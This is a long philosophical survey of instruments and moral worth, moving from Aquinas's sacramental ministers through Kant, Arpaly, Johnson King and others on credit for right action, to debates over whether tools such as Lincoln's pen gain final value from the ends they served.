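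Toth (2022), in *Sine qua non Causes and Their Discontents*, traces the idea after Aquinas from Scotus, through William of Ockham and others, to Gabriel Biel in the fifteenth century. Toth shows that it eventually raised worries about occasionalism, the view that God alone causes everything and created things only provide the occasions. If the water does nothing in baptism, perhaps fire does nothing when cotton burns, and God burns the cotton whenever a fire is near it. Biel did not go that far. In a translated passage titled *Gabriel Biel*, he contrasts the coin with causes that act by a power of their own and concludes that no natural cause can be like the coin.

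The coin suggests that we can test whether a thing really contributes to an end by changing what it is made of while keeping all the rules and promises the same. The king could have issued tin or leather coins, and their owners would have been just as rich, but a surgeon with a leather scalpel could not save anyone. She may also need a badge to enter the operating theatre, and the hospital could replace that with a password. Although the patient's life may depend on the badge as much as on the scalpel, only the scalpel opens his airway.

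But real coins contribute more than Aquinas allows. A treasurer pays the hundred pounds only after he sees the king's stamp on the coin. According to Aquinas, a voice has a passing power to put a thought in someone's mind, and the coin should have a similar power. Its shape shows the treasurer the stamp, which gets him to pay, so the coin is an instrument of the king. A coin would contribute nothing only if the person paying, like God, already knew everything and did not need to look at it. Letters, badges and banknotes also contribute to what people do with them, though only through the people who read them.

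The two models also require different things of a user. The owner of the coin has to know what the king promised, and he will not get any more money by polishing the coin. A carpenter has to know about wood and blades, and he can make a better couch by sharpening his axe. Aquinas thinks a minister of a sacrament uses a real instrument but needs to know hardly more than the owner of the coin.

### Wicked and unbelieving ministers

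Aquinas held that sacraments are God's instruments and that the people who perform them are too, so he had to decide how wicked or ignorant a minister could be before the sacrament failed. Christians had argued about this for centuries. Cyprian, a third-century bishop, held that heretics could not baptise anyone. Augustine later argued against the Donatist movement in North Africa that the evil lives of ministers do not invalidate the sacraments.

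Aquinas agrees with Augustine. An instrument acts by the power of whoever moves it, so its other qualities do not affect the result, just as water runs equally well through a lead pipe and a silver one. A wicked priest can therefore give people as good a baptism as a saintly one can, although he sins by doing so. The saintly priest's prayers may still win them something extra. In a passage that appears on a blog as part of *Summary Against Modern Thought*, Aquinas adds that people could never be confident of their salvation if a minister's malice could block a sacrament.

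Unlike a pipe, a minister also moves himself. People wash each other to get clean, to stay healthy or for fun, so something has to make a particular washing a baptism. A carpenter determines what his axe does by moving it, but a minister has to determine what he is doing by intending to do what the Church does. He expresses this intention when he says "I baptize thee".

The minister's intention can be slight. A priest whose mind wanders still performs a baptism, because he meant to when he started. A priest who thinks baptism has no effect on the soul also performs one, because he knows the Church means to confer a sacrament by this rite and he can intend to do what the Church does. Aquinas also prefers the view that the Church's words are enough, unless the minister or the recipient expresses a contrary intention.

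Someone who performs the rite as a joke, however, baptises nobody. Aquinas contrasts the joker with a priest who really means to baptise a woman but plans to abuse her afterwards. The priest sins gravely, but the baptism is valid, because an earlier act does not depend on what he plans to do later. Aquinas compares him to a servant who carries alms to the poor with a wicked intention, which spoils the servant's own act but not his master's good act of sending them.

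A minister must know how to perform the rite, and he must know of the Church's practice in order to intend to follow it. He does not have to know that grace exists or is worth having, and his judgement of that end does not have to govern what he does. If he came to think baptism worthless but kept performing it for the salary, his baptisms would work as well as before.

### What takes the place of the user's knowledge

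The minister needs so little because he can leave the end to God, the principal agent, who knows what grace is for, wants people to have it and has the power to give it. Aquinas says that a sacrament gets its power from God, who instituted it, and not from the minister who applies it.

A craftsman who works alone has nobody else to rely on for the result. A passer-by attempting emergency surgery may sincerely intend to do what surgeons do, but no surgeon is guiding his hand, and the scalpel will cut wherever he puts it. The manufacturer designed the scalpel for surgery but is not there to guide the cut. Aquinas believed that God acts through all created things, which would include the passer-by. But God has promised nothing about emergency surgery, so the passer-by cannot count on his cut to succeed as a priest can count on a baptism.

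A lone user's purpose also affects more than a minister's does. The priest who plans to abuse a woman performs the same rite as a good priest and carries out his plan only afterwards. A torturer's purpose determines whether, whom and where he cuts. No higher agent has given the cutting a good end, so he cannot say that it is good in itself and that only his further plans are bad.

People who work in organisations fall somewhere between the minister and the lone craftsman. A nurse may think a drug is useless, give it exactly as the doctor prescribed and see the patient recover. Like the unbelieving priest, she has relied on someone else to know why it was worth giving. But doctors, unlike Aquinas's God, make mistakes. If the doctor writes down ten times the right dose, a nurse who knows only how to follow prescriptions will give it. So she needs to know more than the minister does, though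 not everything the doctor knows, because she has to be able to tell when something has gone badly wrong.

The alms example can also be reversed. Suppose a cruel master sends poisoned bread to the poor, and a kind servant delivers it because he thinks it is a gift. The bread harms them despite his kindness. If people simply intend whatever their institution intends, they serve a good end only when the institution has one, and somebody has to know whether it does. A prison doctor who follows this rule may treat every patient skillfully and never find out whether he is curing them or preparing them for another interrogation.

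## Good will, moral knowledge and credit for right use, from Kant to the present

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued, much as Plato had, that people can misuse almost any asset. But he thought that they need a good will to use it well, not expertise. Philosophers since Kant have argued about when a person deserves credit, which they call moral worth, for doing the right thing. They disagree about whether a person can earn it without knowing that her act is right.

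### Good will without expertise

Kant begins by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit, judgement, courage, power, wealth and health can all become harmful if the will that uses them is bad. Even calm self-control makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more repulsive. The list resembles the one in the *Euthydemus*, except that Socrates exempts wisdom, while Kant includes intelligence and judgement. He has in mind people like the skilled torturer, who has plenty of both.

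A person with a good will does what is right because it is right. Kant says this is more than wishing, because she uses every means in her power. If she still fails through bad luck or lack of ability, her will is worth just as much, and he compares it to a jewel that shines by itself. So a passer-by who attempts an emergency cut on a choking man may have a perfectly good will even if the man dies, but not if he had a telephone beside him and never thought of calling a doctor. A good will therefore makes people try to find out what they need to know, though it does not guarantee that they will succeed.

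Kant thinks it is much easier to know what is right than to know surgery. Suppose someone with no experience of the world is tempted to make a promise he does not intend to keep. He only has to ask whether he could want everyone in his position to do the same. He could not, because nobody would then believe promises. Kant says ordinary people use this test like a compass, without stating it, and need no philosophy to know how to be honest and good. At most they need someone like Socrates to draw their attention to what they already know. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, only a few trained philosophers know the good.

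Kant soon adds the qualification that people have desires that conflict with their duties, so they invent reasons why a duty does not apply to them, and that philosophy can help them resist. This is a good account of a man who talks himself out of keeping a promise, but a worse one of people who reason sincerely and get the wrong answer because everyone around them does. In slave-owning societies, for example, many people thought they had a duty to return escaped slaves. Kant could say that they had not applied the test honestly, but then he would have to show that every sincere moral mistake involves some dishonesty, which is hard to believe.

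### The honest shopkeeper

Kant's best-known example of right conduct without moral worth is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the customers get honest service, but the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for it. A motive that has nothing to do with morality leads to right actions only by chance, and will lead to wrong ones when circumstances change.

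Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, agrees about the shopkeeper but thinks that unreliability is not the main problem. Even if honesty were always profitable, so that wanting a profit never led him to cheat, she thinks he would deserve no credit. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* because it is scandalous. This reader has picked a very good novel, but for a reason that does not interest a literary critic. The shopkeeper has picked the right price for a reason that has nothing to do with why it is right.

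This seems correct about credit, but the child buying from the shopkeeper cares more about reliably getting a fair price. A market in which honesty is always profitable serves her just as well as a virtuous shopkeeper does. A town that wants fair prices may therefore do better to check shopkeepers' scales than to examine their motives.

Kant also denies moral worth to the actions of a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. He thinks this man deserves praise and encouragement, but that his actions first acquire moral worth when grief has driven out all his sympathy and he still helps out of duty. Arpaly explains the contrast differently. She thinks a person who keeps helping through severe depression may have had the same motive all along as someone who helps only in good times, but cares more. Someone who gives to charity on a Sunday morning only because her credit card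 is within reach of the bed may also have that motive, but she cares so little that she deserves hardly any praise.

### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly holds that a person deserves credit for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right, and that the more she cares about those reasons, the more credit she deserves. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view. A surgeon who opens a man's airway because he cannot breathe earns credit on this account, even if she never thinks about morality.

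Arpaly argues that wanting to do what is right is not enough to earn credit for doing it. Her example is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and holds back only because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly concludes that he deserves no credit, because his reason for sparing Tamara is her ethnicity, which has no bearing on why killing her would be wrong.

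The torturer who believes in his cause is like Ron, except that he also does the wrong thing. Arpaly holds that a person earns no credit merely for being devoted to a cause she wrongly thinks is moral. But she allows that people can have mixed motives, as Hans Miklas does in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*. Miklas joins the Nazi party partly out of hatred and partly because he wants social justice and an end to corruption. When he sees that the regime has brought more injustice and corruption, he denounces it in public, knowing that this will destroy him. A torturer who gave up his post on learning that confessions saved nobody would likewise give us some reason to think he had cared about saving people.

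Accounts like this one can affect which theory of right and wrong we accept. Markovits argues that hers has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Suppose a woman pulls a child out of a river for the child's sake, without thinking about the total happiness in the world. If that total is what makes the rescue right, she did not act for the right reason and so deserves no credit on Markovits's account, which seems absurd. Markovits counts this result against utilitarianism, but a utilitarian could count it against her account of credit instead, since he can say that good motives are whichever ones it is useful to praise.

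### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's main example comes from Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down a river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When he gets the chance, he cannot bring himself to do it. He concludes that he is weak and will have to remain a bad boy.

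Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he could not turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought he was just soft-hearted. In Arpaly's account, Huck has spent weeks talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He even apologises to Jim, to his own surprise. On this reading, Huck protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is why protecting him is right. So Huck deserves credit, although he believes he is doing wrong.

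On this view, a villain need not deserve much credit for a moment of pity. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote in his diaries about feeling compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness. Arpaly supposes that he once gave in, at the end of a tiring day, and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She thinks he would deserve almost no credit, because he usually overcame his compassion easily and gave in only because he was tired. Huck's concern for Jim, by contrast, is strong enough to override everything he believes about his duty.

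Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, especially given its final part. There Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's absurdly complicated plan to free Jim from a hut, and the two boys fill the hut with rats and snakes for fun while Jim waits. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Huck has fully grasped that Jim is a person. But Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy could act as she describes, and surely some boys do.

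Kantians can also try to show that Huck acts from duty. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) argues that he acts from an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. If an implicit commitment is enough for acting from duty, Kant can give Huck credit and has little left to disagree with Arpaly about. But ordinary reason then looks less like a compass that people consult, because when Huck consults his conscience, he concludes that he should turn Jim in.

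Arpaly admits that Huck's ignorance is a serious fault, since a person who mistakes his virtues for vices will probably try to get rid of them. She adds that some right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard to do without good moral judgement. Huck could see Jim's face and hear him talk, but a voter never meets most of the people her vote affects. The same is true of anyone using a tool that works at a distance, such as an aeroplane, so a person who relies on Huck's kind of sensitivity may do much worse with such a tool than with a raft.

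### Doing the right thing on purpose

In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King (2018) argues that Huck does the right thing only by accident. On her view, people deserve credit for acting rightly only when they were trying to. Trying involves wanting to do whatever is right, thinking about what that is, and then doing what one believes to be right because it is right. Huck thinks about what is right but then does the opposite of what he concludes is right.

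Her argument depends on what it takes to do something on purpose. Suppose a bored prisoner taps on a pipe only to make a pleasing rhythm. His taps happen to spell "help" in Morse code, and someone comes. He made each tap on purpose, and together the taps were a call for help, but he did not call for help on purpose. Likewise, Huck protects Jim on purpose, and protecting Jim is right, but Huck does not do the right thing on purpose.

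A defender of Arpaly can reply that the prisoner had no interest in being rescued, which is the point of calling for help, whereas Huck cares about Jim, for whose sake he should do right by him. In *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, Coates (2021) appeals to conditional reasons, which count in favour of an act only if some condition holds. He argues that once we take these into account, acts done for the reasons that make them right no longer seem right by accident. Nathan Howard, in *One Desire Too Many*, thinks that arguments like Johnson King's rest on a misunderstanding of how moral worth is related to luck, and so give us no reason to think a good person must want to do right as such.

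Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, finds a problem for both sides. It seems that a person can't earn credit by accident, and that credit depends on what she actually did, not on what she might have done in other circumstances. But part of what makes her success non-accidental is that she would still have succeeded if things had been a little different. Isserow concludes that philosophers need to rethink which kind of accident matters. The same problem affected the test for governing knowledge, which asks what a user would have done if she had judged the end bad. Fearnley, who shares Arpaly's general view, accepts that moral worth depends partly on what a person would have done in other circumstances, and includes this in the account of moral worth.

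Johnson King also answers philosophers who find her ideal person unattractive. Michael Smith called the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, "a fetish or moral vice", arguing that good people care directly about honesty and their friends and families. She replies that philosophers have usually reached this verdict by comparing a person who wants to do right but has false beliefs with a person who wants to be fair and has true ones. But someone who wants to be fair can be just as badly mistaken about fairness. When both people have true beliefs and do the same things, neither seems worse.

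She also doubts that the features that make acts right are special. If a way of sharing out food is right because it is fair, it may be fair because it gives more to people in greater need, and that will have a further explanation. A person could care about any step in this series, and she sees no reason why caring about one step should earn credit when caring about another does not.

Ron is the hardest case for her. He wants to do the right thing, does what he thinks is right, and succeeds. Johnson King separates people's motives from their beliefs, so she can praise his wish to do right and condemn his beliefs. She can also say that he has hardly tried, since trying includes honest inquiry. But suppose he has thought hard and still believes that only Jewish lives matter. He is then like a traveller who sets off for the right town and gets there because two errors on his map cancel out.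 It would be odd to say that the traveller reached the town on purpose, so Johnson King probably needs to add that people's beliefs must lead them to the right act in a suitable way.

In her later book *Praiseworthiness*, which she discusses in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she moves closer to her opponents. She now holds that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it, and can earn "extra credit" by deliberately doing good as a result. She can therefore praise Huck for caring about Jim but deny him the extra credit for doing right. On this view, much of the disagreement about Huck is about which of his achievements deserves praise.

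### Whether a person must know that her act is right

Paulina Sliwa (2015), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the person does it out of concern for doing what is right and because she knows that it is right. Ron has the concern, and his belief that he should not kill Tamara is true, but he does not know it because he inferred it from a false principle. On Sliwa's account, he therefore gets no credit. Huck gets none either, if he really has no idea that helping Jim is right. Someone who thinks Huck deserves credit could say that he knows this at some level but fails to recognise that he knows it.

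Plato's *Meno* suggests a doubt about this requirement, since a true belief can lead people to the right act as surely as knowledge can. In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Sinhababu (2024) offers a counterexample in which two people each text a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer, while the other gets an answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to say exactly what the rabbi would have said. Both people now have a true belief and an excellent reason for it, but only the first has knowledge. Such cases are named after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 made famous the point that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Sinhababu thinks that if both people then do the right thing, they deserve the same credit. He directs the example against Sliwa and against J. J. Cunningham, who requires people to know how to respond to the reasons that make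 an act right.

Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that such cases do not convincingly show that moral knowledge is unnecessary. One way to resist them is to separate credit for trying from credit for succeeding. Suppose two archers shoot equally well, but a gust of wind blows one arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so both hit the target. Both archers deserve praise for the shot, but only the one whose arrow flew undisturbed deserves full credit for hitting the target. Similarly, both people deserve praise for seeking a rabbi's advice, but the one whom the thief answered was lucky to do the right thing.

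But moral worth is supposed to measure how well an act reflects on the person, and the theft of a phone across town reflects on neither of them. Sinhababu is right on that understanding of moral worth. His view can also explain Ron, as long as Ron has no good reason for his belief about whose lives matter. It also fits the case of Dorfman, the poisoner who is no less to blame for having a true belief about his arsenic rather than knowledge.

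### Relying on someone else's judgement

Both people who text the rabbi rely on moral testimony, meaning that they believe something is right or wrong because someone else said so. On Alison Hills's 2009 account, they don't understand why it is right or wrong, even when the answer really comes from the rabbi. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to suspect that it raises moral questions. Without thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Because the friend is trustworthy, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why.

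Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in similar cases. Suppose someone offers Eleanor meat grown in a laboratory without killing an animal. If she understood her friend's reasons, she could work out whether they still applied, but she doesn't, so she will have to ask again. Hills also thinks that Eleanor's refusal to eat meat lacks moral worth, because she is not responding to the reasons that make it right.

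Hills's argument is more convincing when applied to people who could easily think the question through themselves than to people who have good reason to distrust their own judgement. A young doctor who knows she becomes too attached to her patients may do well to ask a wiser colleague whether to continue a painful treatment. Asking is then a sign that she takes the question seriously, and Sliwa holds that acts done on good moral advice can have moral worth.

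A decision that the doctor borrowed from a wise colleague is as good for the patient as one she reached alone. Relying on advice differs from relying on God, as Aquinas's minister does, because the doctor has to choose her adviser. Even if she takes every moral decision on advice, she needs enough moral judgement of her own to tell a wise colleague from one who is merely confident.

### The relief pilot

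Suppose a flood has cut off a village, and a pilot drops crates of food and medicine exactly where the villagers need them. The drop saves lives, and is the right thing to do. The pilot could have any of these motives:

- **Orders:** He drops whatever his commander tells him to drop, and would have dropped bombs just as readily.
- **Sympathy:** His teachers told him that the villagers are enemies and that it is wrong to feed them. He still believes it, but he flies low, sees how hungry they are and cannot turn back.
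- **Luck:** He dumps the crates to save fuel, and they land in the right field.
- **Advice:** He wants to do what is right, and an officer whose judgement he has good reason to trust has told him that feeding the villagers is right. He could not explain why.
- **Full understanding:** He knows that the villagers will starve without food and why that matters more than which side they are on. He makes the drop for their sake and because it is right.

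| Motive | The end was served | Moral knowledge governed the use | The user deserves credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Yes | Not the pilot's | No |
| Sympathy | Yes | No | Arpaly and Markovits: yes. Kant, Sliwa and Johnson King: not for doing right |
| Luck | Yes | No | No |
| Advice | Yes | Yes, at second hand | Sliwa and Johnson King: yes. Hills and Arpaly: no |
| Full understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

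The pilot made the drop under orders, so his commander's moral knowledge may have governed it. If the commander sent the plane because the villagers were starving, he deserves credit for sending it. The pilot might say that he obeyed because he thinks soldiers have a duty to obey. That makes him a little like Ron, because he is trying to do right by following a principle that would also have required him to bomb the village if ordered.

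The sympathetic pilot fails the test for governing knowledge in an unusual way, because he judged the end bad and fed the villagers anyway. Nothing he would call moral knowledge guided him, but his awareness of their hunger did, since he would have flown home if they had looked well fed. On Arpaly's view, this is enough for credit. Kant would call him kind, and the Kantian who defends Huck could find in him implicit respect for the villagers as people.

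Kant could credit the pilot who acts on advice, because he acts from duty, but would add that the pilot could have worked out the answer himself. Arpaly's view implies that the pilot earns no credit unless the villagers' need also moves him, because the drop's rightness is not one of the things that make it right. That seems harsh, since he took the trouble to ask, and Johnson King's view, which gives him partial credit, fits his case better.

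The differences between the pilots begin to matter to the villagers when something unexpected happens. Suppose that as the plane approaches, armed men are loading the last delivery onto trucks. The pilot under orders releases the crates. The sympathetic pilot probably does the same, because he can see hungry children running across the field. The pilot who relied on advice has to radio his officer and hope for an answer. The pilot who understands why the food matters can see that the reason for dropping it may no longer hold, and he can circle while he thinks. He still has to find out whether the men are stealing the food or delivering it, which he can't learn from understanding why hunger is bad.

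## Whether a tool gains value from the end it served

The relief pilot's aeroplane deserves no credit for feeding the village, because it made no choices. But a tool can still have value without earning credit, and people often value one more because of what someone did with it. They hang an old aeroplane from a museum ceiling or keep a pen in a glass case. Philosophers disagree about whether the tool itself has gained any value.

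### Hegel's plough

The early nineteenth-century German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel ranked tools above some of the ends they serve. In the *Science of Logic*, he calls the plough "more honourable" than the enjoyments it immediately provides, because the plough lasts while people forget the enjoyments. He adds that tools give people power over nature, whereas people's own ends keep them subject to it. For example, a plough lets a farmer choose what his field grows, even though he can't choose whether to be hungry.

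Both reasons rest on Hegel's view that a dinner is a limited end, with nothing especially rational about it, while the reasoning that went into getting the dinner remains in the plough. He also speaks of the "cunning of reason", by which a person puts a tool between himself and the world and lets it wear out in his place, as a farmer lets stones blunt the ploughshare rather than hurt his hands.

Hegel soon qualifies this. He concludes that even houses and clocks, which look like ends compared with the tools that made them, are just further means, because they too serve their purpose only by wearing away. So the plough ranks above a passing enjoyment, but it is not an end in any deeper sense.

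Lasting longer does not make a tool better than what it was used to produce. A thumbscrew, for example, lasts longer than the confession it forces. A plough may be worth more than a dinner because it will help produce many more dinners, but that only makes it more useful. Every plough also gives people power over nature, whether it fed a village or an invading army. Hegel gives a reason to respect tools in general, but that reason does not depend on what anyone achieved with a particular tool.

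### What makes a knife a good knife

When people call a tool good, they usually mean that it works well. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* (1963) that an instrument is good when it serves some purpose well. Suppose a man carving meat wants smooth slices and calls the sharper of two knives better. For him, the better knife is the one that cuts more smoothly. Whether the sharper knife does so is a matter of fact, so he can be wrong about it.

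In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, the next chapter of the same book, von Wright says that the value of an end is "totally irrelevant" to whether something is useful for it. A torturer can therefore have an excellent scalpel, as Plato's account of expert users also implied. Von Wright would call a hammer poor if its handle broke easily, and might call it bad if it drove nails efficiently but damaged the wood. Neither judgment is about whether the carpenter ought to be building the house.

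On this view, a tool's past matters mainly as a guide to its future. Von Wright says that we would hardly call one knife better than another if we meant only how they had cut before. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) turns his account into a formal logic in which people judge a means by how well it has worked for them. But the view doesn't explain why the past of a pen displayed in a glass case would matter, since nobody needs to know how well that pen will write.

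Von Wright also mentions a man who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather. He says that this preference has nothing to do with instrumental goodness, which is surely right. He also says that the man is only expressing a liking, which is doubtful, because the man may be responding to a different kind of value.

### Two contrasts that philosophers ran together

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, allowed for such a value by separating two contrasts. The first is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The second is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. Philosophers had often treated the two contrasts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that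 the term "intrinsic value" traditionally covers both the value a thing has "in itself" and the value it has "for its own sake". Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, says that separating the contrasts has since become commonplace.

The two contrasts give four possibilities:

| | Because of what it is like in itself | Because of its relations to other things |
|---|---|---|
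| **Valuable for its own sake** | Happiness | A pen that someone used to sign a great document |
| **Valuable as a means** | A scalpel, for its sharp edge | A key, because it fits a certain lock |

If there were really only one contrast, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty.

Dale Dorsey argued in 2012 that instrumental value can be intrinsic, because it can be a disposition that a thing has in itself. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a scalpel's edge may give it the power to help save a life even if it never leaves its wrapper. This is a problem for G. E. Moore and others who equate final value with intrinsic value, because intrinsic value would no longer distinguish ends from means.

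Tucker gives some reason for doubt in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, where he says that a knife's instrumental value depends on its shape, but also on the laws of nature and on how good its results are. In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, he later defended Moore's view that intrinsic value is the basic kind, arguing that the leading accounts of final value describe either intrinsic value under another name or something less fundamental. But even if Dorsey is right, a tool cannot gain his kind of value from the end it served. If a surgeon uses one scalpel and a torturer uses another that is just as sharp, both scalpels have this value equally, and they had it before they were used.

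Korsgaard's example for the top right cell is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it kept them warmer, and they may list the coat with travel and peace of mind among their hopes. Yet nobody would care about coats if people did not get cold.

Korsgaard also argued more generally that final value can be extrinsic because things get their value from the interest people take in them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, think this confuses the features that make a thing valuable with whatever makes those features matter. A chess move is legal because of the position on the board, but the position matters only because people adopted the rules. Similarly, a scalpel could be valuable for its shine, a feature of the scalpel itself, even if shine mattered only because people liked it. To fill the top right cell, we need something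 whose relations to other things are the features that make it valuable.

### Lincoln's pen

In 1863 Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared that people enslaved in the rebel states were free. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness, and his best-known example is the pen that Lincoln used. His argument runs roughly as follows:

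1. The pen was the means by which Lincoln did a great deal of good.
2. That use is over, so the pen's value today need not lie in what anyone will do with it.
3. It is still reasonable to value the pen for its own sake, and the world would be poorer without it.
4. Without its history as a means, the pen would probably have no such value.
5. So the pen has final value because of what Lincoln used it for.

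Another pen would have done just as well, but the first step requires only that this one had a share in causing the result.

The third step is the most open to question. A critic could say that the pen is merely useful, because museum visitors learn from it and find it moving. But suppose the pen is lost in a fire and a curator secretly replaces it with an identical one. Visitors learn as much as before and are just as moved. Anyone who thinks the museum has still lost something, even setting aside the deception, has some sympathy with Kagan's view. This reaction relies on the common assumption that an object valued for its history is irreplaceable, which Matthes questions in *Engaging with the Past*.

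Disposable scalpels are a harder case for Kagan's view. When a hospital throws away the scalpel that a surgeon used to save a choking man, nothing of value seems to be lost, although saving him was a great good. Kagan could say that the hospital destroys a little final value every time, which is hard to believe, or that only exceptionally important events give tools such value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest another answer: each of Napoleon's hats may be worth much less if many of them survive. Surgeons have saved lives with many scalpels, so each one may have little value for the same reason. But if rarity matters, the pen's value does not come only from the good that Lincoln did with it.

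### Diana's dress and the gun at Verdun

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They say people who idolise Diana value the dress because it was hers, not simply as a way of feeling connected to her. They compare it to an untouched wilderness, which people may value even if they can never visit it.

If the dress is valuable for its own sake, that is because of who owned it, so perhaps the pen is valuable only because it was Lincoln's. To test this, we can imagine a second pen that he used only to write laundry lists. If the first pen is worth more for its own sake than the second, its use must have added to its value.

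Another of their examples is a gun used at Verdun, one of the deadliest battles of the First World War. In their view, such objects get their value from the importance of something else, and terrible events can be important. A museum might display a torturer's scalpel for that reason. So if history gives tools final value, it can do so even when their users' ends were not good.

### Whether the value belongs to a fact or to our remembering

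Many philosophers think that only facts, or states of affairs, can have ultimate value. They would attribute the value to the fact that the pen Lincoln used still exists, rather than to the pen. The pen's connection with Lincoln is part of this fact, though not part of the pen itself, so the fact can be valuable in itself. If that is right, the top right cell is empty after all.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation, because if it is good that a wilderness exists, it is good because the wilderness is valuable. They also ask which fact is supposed to be valuable. It might be good that the dress exists or that it goes on existing, or it might only be bad if someone destroyed it on purpose. A person can think the dress is worth preserving without thinking it makes the world better.

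Ingmar Persson suggested to them that the valuable fact is that the dress belonged to Diana. This avoids the charge of getting things backwards, but they find that fact a strange thing to value. The fact that Lincoln used a particular pen is just as strange to value. It was good that he signed the proclamation, but it does not seem to matter that he used this pen rather than the one beside it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suspect that philosophers favour facts as the bearers of value because those philosophers assume that people respond to value only by preferring things or bringing them about. We always prefer, or bring about, that something be the case. But we can also cherish or protect an object, and then our attitude is towards the object itself. This is a good reason to allow that objects can have value. It gives less support to Kagan, who says that destroying the pen "would diminish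 the value of the world as such". That sounds like a claim about whether it is good that the pen exists, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that Kagan does not resist attributing the value to a fact instead.

The value might instead belong to the way we remember. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) accepts that people value mementos for the connection they provide, and value that connection in its own right. But it asks whether the memento is what ultimately matters or only adds value to something larger. Lincoln's pen, for example, might add value to the way people remember emancipation.

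This reply is stronger than the one about facts. If the pen lay at the bottom of the sea and everyone who had heard of Lincoln had died, it is hard to see how the world would still be better for having it. A wilderness without visitors at least has living things in it. But this reply does not require treating the pen as only a means to remembering. Visiting Lincoln's own pen may honour what he did better than visiting a copy, even if both visitors go home with the same thoughts.

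### Whether final value can come from something else

Tucker argues that neither the pen nor Diana's dress can have final value, which on one standard definition does not come from the value of anything else. On Kagan's account, the pen has final value because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was valuable. The pen's value therefore comes from the value of emancipation. Tucker thinks the dress's value likewise depends on the value of Diana's life, because the dress would have a different value if she had been a villain.

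He reaches the same result with two other definitions of final value. Under the first, a thing has final value only if it is appropriate to care about it for its own sake. Under the second, it must add directly to the value of the world. He says that under either definition, we would have to explain the pen's value by the value of something else.

Tucker's standard seems too strict. Suppose a stranger pulls a child out of a river. The mother is grateful to him because her child matters, but she is grateful to him for his own sake, not to get anything from him. People can likewise keep Lincoln's pen because emancipation mattered, without wanting anything further from the pen. Tucker could reply that a stranger, unlike a pen, is worth caring about anyway. That is true, but it does not explain the mother's special gratitude, which she owes him only because of what he did for her child.

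Tucker thinks the pen and the dress have sentimental value, the capacity to stir people's feelings. He does not consider this value trivial, but says it is always value for particular people. Lincoln's pen seems to have value beyond that only because so many people feel strongly about Lincoln. Tucker points out that some people love what others hate. If being loved were enough to make a thing good, and being hated enough to make it bad, the same thing could be both good and bad.

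This shows that we cannot infer that the pen is valuable just from people valuing it. But a slaveholder who hated the pen because of what Lincoln did with it would be making a moral mistake, while someone who felt nothing for Diana's dress might not be mistaken about anything. Because emancipation was good, there is a stronger case that everyone has reason to recognise the pen's value than the dress's.

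### A signer who did not understand the document

Suppose Lincoln had signed the proclamation without understanding it. A clerk had written it and slipped it into a pile of routine papers, and Lincoln had signed them all with the same pen. Suppose too that the courts had upheld it and it had freed just as many people.

Kagan's account suggests that this pen would be as valuable as the real one, because he traces most or all of the pen's final value to its role as a means, and that role is the same in both cases. Tucker's case in which Diana is a villain suggests the opposite. If the value of her dress depends on how she lived, some of the pen's value may depend on what Lincoln was doing when he used it. Part of what people honour in the real pen is his decision to free the slaves, and in this story he never made that decision.

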